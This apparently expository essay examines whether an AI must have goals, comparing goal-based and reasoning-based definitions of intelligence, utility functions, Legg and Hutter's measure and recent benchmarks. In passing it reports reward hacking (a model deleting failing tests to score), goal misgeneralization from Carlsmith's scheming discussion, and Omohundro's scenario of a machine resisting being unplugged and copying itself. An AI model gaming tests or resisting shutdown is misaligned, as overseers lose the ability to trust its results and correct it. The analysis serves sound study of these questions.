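# Does an AI without goals count as an AI? Definitions of general intelligence and the role of utility functions in models of agents

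## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what "intelligence" means, including whether an intelligent system must have goals. Some definitions include goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal" by acting in the world. Other definitions are based on versatile reasoning, learning and understanding, and do not include goals.

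A system that reasons well about almost any subject but does nothing for the sake of its effects counts as an AI under one kind of definition but not the other. An AI without goals is a contradiction in terms if pursuing goals is part of what "AI" means, but an open engineering possibility if intelligence is versatility in reasoning. A group led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build such a system, which they call Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

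Engineers have similar trouble with the term "intelligent system". Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, finds three criteria in use. Some people count a system as intelligent if it uses AI methods, which is circular, since the methods got their name from the intelligent behaviour they were meant to produce. Others ask whether it acts as an agent that achieves goals, but success means something different for each task. A third group compares it with human cognitive abilities, but people disagree on which model of those abilities to use. Molina describes the typical properties of intelligent systems instead of defining which systems qualify.

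The definition of AI matters because several well-known arguments about AI risk begin from the premise that an AI has goals. Someone who accepts that premise as a matter of definition may then apply the arguments to systems that have no goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) considers a reader who insists that intelligence is goal-driven by definition. Shah would tell that reader that perhaps nobody should build superintelligent AI, because people could build other things that are as useful and lack the corresponding risks. Those other systems would behave the same way whether or not they were called AI.

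### Three separate questions

Whether a system is intelligent, whether it is an agent, and whether a given argument about danger applies to it are separate questions, but people often answer them together. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, reviewed definitions of artificial general intelligence and found that they seem to require both generality, the ability to serve many purposes, and agency, the ability to act on an environment. Under such a definition, a system that can reason about any subject but does not act on an environment is not a general intelligence.

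Bengio and his co-authors distinguish intelligence (acquiring and using knowledge), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference) and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They illustrate affordances with a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They claim that a system needs all three properties to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would remove most of that danger.

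Bengio's group, like many computer scientists, defines agents as things that observe and act in order to achieve goals. When it is unclear whether a system has goals, it is more useful to define an agent as any system that acts on its surroundings. An agent can then be called "goal-directed" if it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause, and does so across varied circumstances. A goal-free system does not choose its outputs for their expected outcomes.

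### Policy, reward and expected utility

A policy is the rule that gives a system's output for every history of inputs. A thermostat's policy can be written in one line, while a large language model's policy takes billions of learned numbers to compute. Anything that turns inputs into outputs has a policy, so having one does not imply having a purpose.

A reward is a score that people or software attach to behaviour in order to train or test a system. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training with rewards, a function takes the situation before an action, the action itself and the situation after it, and returns a number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of these numbers, usually with later ones counting for less:

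E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

The score belongs to the training apparatus. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the finished system represents the score anywhere, or wants it.

A utility function also produces numbers, but it attaches them to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone or something prefers. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the products:

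EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

Suppose a chess player can accept a draw or launch an attack that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. Let a win be worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The draw has an expected utility of 0.5 and the attack has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so an expected utility maximiser attacks. Now suppose a draw would almost certainly secure first place in the tournament, so the player values it at 0.9. The attack is still worth 0.6, so the maximiser takes the draw.

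The chances are the same in both cases and only the preferences differ. The calculation therefore uses both chances and preferences, but someone can have one without the other. A commentator, for example, may know that the attack works 60 per cent of the time and not care who wins. A goal-free predictor, if one can exist, would likewise estimate the chances without preferring any outcome.

"Expected utility maximiser" can mean a system that stores a utility function and uses it to calculate expected utility, or any system whose choices are consistent with that calculation, whatever its internal process. Economists and decision theorists ordinarily use the second, looser sense, in which a rational agent acts *as though* it had beliefs and preferences that fit the calculation.

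### Four things called a "goal"

A model's "goal" can mean several different things. Suppose a company trains a language model to repair software. People may call the training objective, which is to raise the model's average score over many repair jobs, its goal. They also use the word for the reward, which might be 1 when the repaired program passes its tests and 0 when it fails. After release, a customer's instruction to find out why a login page crashes is also a goal. Finally, the word can refer to what the model itself steers towards, meaning the outcome that its choices tend to produce and would still produce by other routes if someone blocked the usual one.

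A training objective is generally distinct from a reward, though the two look the same here because the objective is to collect reward. Developers can instead train a network to predict recorded data. The objective is then accurate prediction, and the network gets no reward for anything its predictions bring about.

The reward is a proxy for what the designers want. A model that deletes the failing tests may receive a reward of 1 without fixing anything. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this problem, called reward hacking, as performing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one.

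What a system steers towards can also differ from what it is rewarded for. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold objects in its training environment, so a model that learns to get *gold things in general* scores just as well as one that learns to get coins, and the training record doesn't show which goal a model has learned. In a room with a coin in one corner and a gold cup in another, the two models may go to different corners.

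The usual name for this is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that the system "appears to optimize" once its environment has changed. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) instead write about internally represented goals, which include both a learned model of reward and any less explicit representation that plays the same role. The two approaches may not always agree, but both are attempts to define the sense of "goal" that determines whether a system is goal-directed. The training objective, the reward and the instruction cannot replace a goal in this sense.

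### Six test systems

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting on a dial and switches the heating on or off. An engineer built in this comparison, rather than the thermostat learning it. The thermostat is clearly not versatile, but whether it has a goal is harder to say, because it keeps the room near 20 degrees even when somebody opens a window. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used the thermostat to raise this difficulty in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's summary, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton's answer is that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour in terms of one.

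A chess engine takes in a position and puts out a move. In a classical engine, programmers supplied the rules, a search through possible continuations and a formula for scoring the positions reached. The engine plays only one game, so it too fails a test of versatility, but Bengio's group counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Omohundro warned in his talk that a chess robot, unless very carefully designed, would resist being unplugged and copy itself onto other machines. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space in which its programmers defined them. The objection seems right for the classical engine, since stopping the operator is not among the moves it scores. But Omohundro had in mind a more powerful machine that learns, improves itself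 and predicts the effects of its actions in the world at large.

The twitching robot is a thought experiment from Shah's post. Its motors jerk regardless of what its sensors register, and intuitively it has no goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) distinguishes it from a robot that wants to twitch for as long as possible, which would have a reason to protect its battery. The twitching robot still poses a problem for theory, because one can write down a utility function that it maximises perfectly. Shah adds that such a machine might contain an accurate model of the future that never affects its motors. It is far less clear whether that version would be intelligent.

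A pretrained language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or fragment, which software uses to generate a continuation. Developers make it by adjusting a neural network until it predicts these fragments well across a vast collection of human writing, and in this test case they train it no further. Its breadth makes it a serious candidate for general intelligence under the reasoning-based definitions. Bengio's group classes it as not goal-directed, but most of the people who wrote its training text had goals. When a prompt describes a person with a plan, the model will produce what such a person might plausibly have written next.

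The Scientist AI predictor takes a statement and a context and outputs its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Its developers intend to train it towards the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is still a specification, which sets requirements for preparing the data but does not give a finished algorithm. The definitions disagree more sharply about this system than about any other on the list, because if it worked as intended, it could answer questions on any subject that language can express but would have no stake in the answers. It is also unclear where the system ends, because the design leaves action to a scaffold, which is software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and feeds back the results. The combined system may have goals even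 if the predictor has none.

The last case is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. It takes in a request and the results of its earlier steps, and outputs text and commands, such as web searches or file edits, which a scaffold carries out. Developers start from a pretrained model and reward it for completing tasks. It clearly acts on its surroundings, so it is an agent in the broad sense of the word. It is harder to say which goal it has, if it has a stable one, because its training objective, reward and instruction may each specify a different goal.

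| System | Training objective | Reward | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | The setting on the dial |
| Classical chess engine | None | None | None beyond the position to play |
| Twitching robot | None | None | None |
| Pretrained language model | Predict the next fragment of text | None | The prompt, as text to continue |
| Scientist AI predictor | Match the probabilities that the evidence supports | None for the effects of its answers | The query |
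| Tool-using language model | Predict text, then raise expected reward | Score for finished tasks | The user's request |

The table has no column for what each system steers towards, and the other columns don't reliably show it. The classical chess engine has neither a training objective nor a reward, yet it picks moves in order to win. The pretrained model has a training objective, and its developers' algorithm adjusted it an enormous number of times to meet that objective, but the model itself may not steer towards anything.

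### The order of judgement

A sensible first step in judging a particular system is to state which definition of intelligence is being used, because goal-based and reasoning-based definitions sometimes disagree. The next step is to check what a utility function adds. If one can be written down for the twitching robot, the existence of one for a more impressive system may tell us very little, although there are separate arguments that capable systems will *come* to maximise utility. The third step is to measure the pursuit of goals directly, in the system's behaviour or its internals. If the system pursues none, we also need to check whether that would still be true after further training and with whatever scaffold people put around the model. Only then can we check, for each argument about danger, whether the system meets the argument's premises.

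## Judging a system by its ability to achieve goals

Several well-known definitions of intelligence mention goals, but not all of them require an intelligent system to have goals of its own. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes strength, money and other things that also help people get what they want. McCarthy thought that intelligence came in degrees, and that a program relying only on well-understood mechanisms could still be "somewhat intelligent".

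Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) goes further and defines an AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish". In a talk, Omohundro added that he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

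Russell's definition refers to the machine's own objectives, so there is nothing to measure in a machine that has none. McCarthy's is more permissive because he defines intelligence as part of the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose goals. Route-planning software, for example, can find the way to almost any address without preferring one address to another.

McCarthy's wording also leaves open how to tell whether a system has a goal. Sutton, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answers that it depends on what an observer finds useful. Matuschak explains that someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. So the thermostat has a goal for the resident but not for the technician. This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "goal", but it won't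 settle a disagreement between two observers who find different descriptions useful.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most precise goal-based definition. It starts with ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and looks for what they have in common. One definition was "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Another, by David Wechsler, who devised some of the standard intelligence tests, included the ability to "act purposefully".

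Legg and Hutter found that the definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment outside itself. The individual succeeds or profits, which implies some goal. It must also learn, because it doesn't fully know the environment in advance. From this they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

One could draw a different conclusion from Legg and Hutter's survey. It includes the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which mentions neither success nor goals. They objected that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. A statement signed by 52 experts listed abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter replied that such abilities help an agent to achieve goals, and that intelligence is the effect of these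 abilities. But someone else could just as well call the abilities themselves intelligence and treat success as evidence of them.

Legg and Hutter even allow that an agent with no objective at all could be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set this possibility aside because they think such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This seems too quick, since people can observe a predictor's knowledge in its answers and use it, whether or not the predictor has a goal. Legg and Hutter could fairly respond that the people asking the questions have then supplied the goal, but this means that the goal need not belong to the system.

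To express the definition mathematically, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. They chose rewards because they did not want to assume that a machine would understand an explanation of the task. Rats don't understand one either, so people who test animals guide them with food. One drawback is that a subject may score poorly either because it could not solve the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

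The measure is the sum, over all environments μ in a set E, of the agent's expected reward in each one multiplied by a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π (pi) is the agent's policy.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a rule giving the probability of each possible observation and reward after every history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
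- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. Some such scheme is necessary because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. When environments are weighted by simplicity, agents that expect the simpler pattern do better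 on average.

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. A generalist gets 0.6 in all three, so it scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. The generalist scores slightly higher overall, even though it does worse than the specialist in the simplest environment.

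Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random does badly because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, also gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and, being fairly complex, has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

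This learner improves further if it has a longer memory or looks beyond the next reward. In one environment, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It earns a small reward each turn it rests there and nothing for climbing, but sliding down earns much more. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless it climbs by chance. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

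No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to estimate the score, a task it describes as "not straightforward". For real systems, the measure is mostly useful for thinking about what a score would have to include.

### How far the score depends on the reference machine

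A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so changing the reference machine changes the weights. In the toy case, reversing the weights greatly widens the generalist's narrow lead. A much smaller change, lengthening the second environment's shortest program from two bits to three, is enough to put the specialist ahead.

| Weights of the three environments | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
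|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| 0.5, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a translation program of only ten bits could change the weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machines were simple.

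Hutter later helped to show how badly the measure could fail without that proviso. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight, every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every policy that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, so later actions make little difference. For any version of AIXI, Leike and Hutter can choose the weights so that its first action is the wrong one, which puts the supposedly most intelligent agent near the bottom of the scale.

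Their more general construction works for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. They take an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. If that environment has enough weight, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and an earlier attempt to derive one mathematically failed. Until someone finds such a definition, they regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

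The choice of reference machine matters more for AIXI than for a system that only predicts a sequence of bits. For the predictor, a different reference machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes by no more than a constant, because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed and can correct itself. An agent, however, learns only about the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that leaving a certain path leads to disaster, it may never leave the path and never find out that it was wrong.

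*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a separate objection to the weights themselves. It supports relating intelligence to decision-making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematics. Neither objection affects the informal definition, which doesn't mention simplicity or reference machines, but together they rule out a single correct score. A claim that one system is slightly more intelligent than another means little without the weights, although a lead that holds under many reasonable weightings is more informative.

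### Who supplies the goal

In this framework, the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter write that the agent's goal is to maximise its reward, but their formula does not require the agent to want anything. The policy π can be any rule that produces actions, and their examples include a program that outputs the digits of a mathematical constant and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Every policy has a universal intelligence score, including the digit program, which no one would say is trying to earn rewards.

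The measure shows how well a system achieves goals that a tester sets for it, but not whether the system has goals of its own.

An intelligent system can also score badly. Leike and Hutter point out that getting the lowest possible score is just as hard as getting the highest, because inverting the rewards turns a perfect maximiser into a perfect minimiser, which needs the same knowledge and planning ability. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might do badly on tests that rewarded making staples. In both cases the low score comes from a mismatch between the system's goal and the tester's, so it doesn't show that the system is stupid.

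A predictor is a clear test case for judging systems by their ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and a predictor has learned this from earlier rounds. It outputs probabilities of 0.04 for no heads, 0.32 for one and 0.64 for two.

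These are the best estimates anyone could give, but the game requires a single guess, so the predictor has no score by itself. To play, it needs a decision rule, such as a line of software that always picks the most probable number. With that rule, the combined system guesses 2 every time and can expect to win 64 dollars in 100 rounds. With a rule that picks the least probable number, it guesses 0 and can expect to win 4 dollars. The predictor calculates the same three probabilities in both cases, so the difference of 60 dollars comes entirely from the rule.

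The coin game is unusually easy because the guess has no effect on the coins. In most environments, a useful rule has to use the predictor to estimate what would follow from each available action, then choose the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, has this structure. It combines an idealised predictor, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, with a rule for maximising expected reward, and only that rule makes it pursue a goal.

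Some environments make it hard to distinguish pursuing a goal from predicting, because a tester can also reward prediction. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit and 0 for every wrong one. Predicting is the action in this task, so a predictor that simply outputs the bit it considers more probable will do well. It would output the same bits without the reward, so the reward does not help explain its behavior, even though an observer could describe it as pursuing the reward.

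### Its own goals or any goals

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In an article arguing that the game-playing program AlphaZero cannot become a general agent, Jebari and Lundborg quote this as the ability to achieve *its* goals. They infer that an agent with very specialised goals could be superintelligent with regard to those goals without being a general agent. The added "its" makes a large difference, because Legg and Hutter's formula covers every computable way of assigning rewards, so an agent has to cope with a great variety of goals to get a high score.

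An online reply to Jebari and Lundborg's article shows the problem with judging a system by its own goals. A system whose only goal is never to act can succeed in almost any environment, and it will outperform humans, who eventually have to act in order to eat. On their reading, it could be superintelligent at this goal, and so could a rock if it had the goal of behaving like a rock. Russell's definition, taken literally, has a similar problem, because a machine can reliably achieve its objectives if they are very easy. To rule out these cases, a definition must require the goals to be varied or difficult.

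*Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (Liron, 2023) defines general intelligence entirely by the variety of goals a system can pursue. An AI is "goal-complete" if it accepts an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. Liron compares it to a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. Manufacturers once built special circuits for each device, but today an electric toothbrush contains a general-purpose chip running a toothbrush program. Liron expects AI to develop the same way, with one general system that people use for whatever they want done. By this definition, Liron considers humans already goal-complete and GPT-4 goal-complete over an unprecedentedly large domain.

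In the comments, readers raised two objections to the definition. The first was based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of optimisation beats blind search on average across *all* possible objectives. Most possible goals would be absurd, such as putting every atom in the universe in a specified position, and a genius would do no better at these than a machine acting randomly. The second was that a machine trying random actions forever will eventually achieve any goal by chance, which would seem to make it goal-complete.

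Liron replied that the same pedantry would count against Turing-completeness, because most possible programs are also far beyond what any real computer can run, and that the random machine is a degenerate case. That is reasonable for an informal concept, but the definition then depends mostly on what "effectively" means. Anyone making it precise would have to say which goals matter and how much, as Legg and Hutter did with their weights, and would face the same problem of justifying the choice.

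Another commenter, a computer engineer, doubted the forecast, arguing that manufacturers adopted general-purpose chips because the chips were cheap and reliable, and that engineers would not give control of a product to a general AI that was less reliable than a simple one. Liron saw no reason to expect general AI to stay unreliable.

A goal-complete AI takes its goal as an *input*, much as a universal computer takes a program. It could sit idle without a goal and still have the ability that the definition describes. It could be very dangerous once somebody gave it a goal, but the danger would depend on the goal and on who supplied it.

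### Objectives in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also mentions objectives. It defines an AI system partly as one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Someone could take this to mean that an AI must have goals, at least in law.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest a much weaker reading of "objective". Explicit objectives are those a developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function to minimise. Implicit objectives are those people can deduce from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions, and they may arise from the training data. A network trained to reduce its prediction error therefore has an objective in the legal sense, even if it does not steer towards any outcome.

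The definition also lists predictions among the possible outputs, so a system that only makes predictions can qualify even if it has no goals for what happens. The guidelines exclude a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, even though it chooses moves in order to win. The definition requires a capacity to infer how to produce outputs, and the Commission did not think that such programs infer in the relevant way. The word "objectives" therefore gives little support to the claim that an AI must want something, though the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could eventually read the Act differently.

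### Verdicts on the six systems

The table shows a rough verdict on each test system. The second column is an informal judgement loosely based on Legg and Hutter's measure, since no one can calculate the real scores.

| System | Ability to achieve goals that others set | AI by Omohundro's definition | AI system in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | Only on a loose reading of "goal" | No |
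| Classical chess engine | Very low outside chess | Yes, but only within the game | No, according to the guidelines |
| Twitching robot | Very low | No | No |
| Pretrained language model | Considerable, but dependent on the prompt and the software around it | Doubtful | Yes, as part of a working product |
| Scientist AI predictor | No score alone; potentially high with a decision rule | No, if it works as intended | Yes, as part of a working product |
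| Tool-using language model | Highest of the six | Probably | Yes |

The twitching robot would collect rewards in any environment that happened to give them for twitching, but it ignores its sensors and so cannot adapt to any other. Shah's version of the robot has an accurate model of the future that never affects its motors, so it has the same policy and gets the same score. Legg and Hutter say they do not care what happens inside the machine. Anyone who thinks the second robot understands more than the first needs another definition to express the difference.

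Legg and Hutter worked on the assumption that a tester would train a system through rewards, as one would a rat, but a tester in 2026 can usually just tell a language model what the task is. The tool-using model can act on a very wide range of goals given this way, so it comes closer than the other five to being goal-complete. The pretrained model can often do something similar if the prompt makes a successful answer the natural continuation of the text, but a different prompt may make failure just as natural.

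With both models, success on a test doesn't show that the system has the tester's goal. If the tool-using model repairs 90 of 100 broken programs, that is good evidence that it can repair software when asked. But it could get the same score if it were steering towards passing the tests, towards whatever the next user asks for, or towards nothing that persists after the job ends. People may still infer from the score that the model "wants" working software, and then worry about what it would do to get more of it.

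## Judging a system by the versatility of its reasoning

Some definitions of intelligence describe what a system can work out without specifying whether it wants anything. One is the statement by 52 experts that Legg and Hutter set aside, which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted for a newspaper in 1994 and reprinted in 1997 as *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. Planning usually serves a goal, but the goal can be someone else's, as when a travel agent plans a customer's holiday without wanting to go.

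Psychologists measure general intelligence by giving many people a varied set of tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and a statistical method called factor analysis extracts the common element, known as *g*. Because of these correlations, a person's score on a vocabulary test gives some indication of how well they reason. Inferring one ability from another is risky with a machine, which may have an enormous vocabulary but no memory of what happened the day before.

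### Ten abilities, scored separately

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They test each ability separately. Their co-authors include Bengio and Omohundro. In 2008, Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI.

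| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed tin are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
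| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Goals play little part in these tests. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and the example task supplies the goal, which is to find an itinerary for a 14-day trip to three cities that includes meeting a friend in Bucharest. No point depends on whether the system cares about the trip. Hendrycks and his co-authors use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. They say that strategically important kinds of AI like this one may arrive before or after AGI.

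Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the total depends on the choice of weights. If long-term memory storage counted twice as much as each other ability, GPT-5 would score about 52 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. Taken literally, this suggests using the lowest of the ten scores, which would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

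A high total also wouldn't show that a system can transfer its abilities to new conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that breadth in this framework means covering many domains, and that the framework doesn't require transfer. The published scores are also out of date. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used figures from the 2025 table, although much stronger models had appeared since GPT-5.

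### Learning with limited time and evidence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited computing power, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, with content that may be unlike anything it has met. A program that sorts a list by a fixed and guaranteed method isn't intelligent in this sense, however fast it runs, because it already has the knowledge and resources it needs. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, isn't either, because it has unlimited computing power.

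Wang offers a criterion for intelligence rather than a way to score it. His definition requires a system to adapt but does not specify for what purpose. In his reasoning program, NARS, goals are one kind of task, alongside questions and new information.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, does propose a measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. The full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training, but at its core is a ratio:

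generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already seen, priors are the relevant knowledge its makers built in, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game of difficulty 6 equally well, and both started with priors worth 2. One needed experience worth 1 and the other needed 10. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 6 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2 for the first program and 6 ÷ (2 + 10) = 0.5 for the second.

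Chollet's first test set, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, the latest pretrained language models still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026 unless they could reason at length before answering. Models that do reason at length can now solve almost all of them. ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in November 2026.

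These scores may partly reflect practice, which counts against a system in Chollet's ratio. While solving the grid puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours, even though the testers' prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

### Games that do not state their goal

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to testing whether a system can find goals for itself. The test consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to select a cell, but no instructions or stated objective. It must discover what the controls do and what completes a level. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game, and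 thinking between actions does not affect it.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that the games test, and explains it as picking out desirable future states from the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". However, the designers fixed a winning condition for every level, so the player has to discover that condition rather than set a goal of its own. A system that only made predictions could do this, for example by estimating a 90 per cent chance that the level will end when the blue block reaches the gap. It would still need a reason to move the block. The human players had one because the foundation paid them five dollars for each game they completed. In its later account of the test, the foundation no longer mentions an intrinsic drive, and says that agents must identify target states from sparse rewards.

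In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1 per cent. By November the best scored close to the maximum, although scores depended heavily on the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for the foundation's standard set-up, which are much lower than the highest scores on the foundation's results page.

| Model | Highest listed ARC-AGI-3 score | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
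| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why a slightly earlier model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in an alternative one. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the alternative also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With that reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

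The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra has reached this, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. So the scores are strong evidence that a system can learn quickly and work out what someone else counts as winning, but they provide little evidence about whether it would set its own goals if there were nothing to win.

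### Intelligence as one of three pillars

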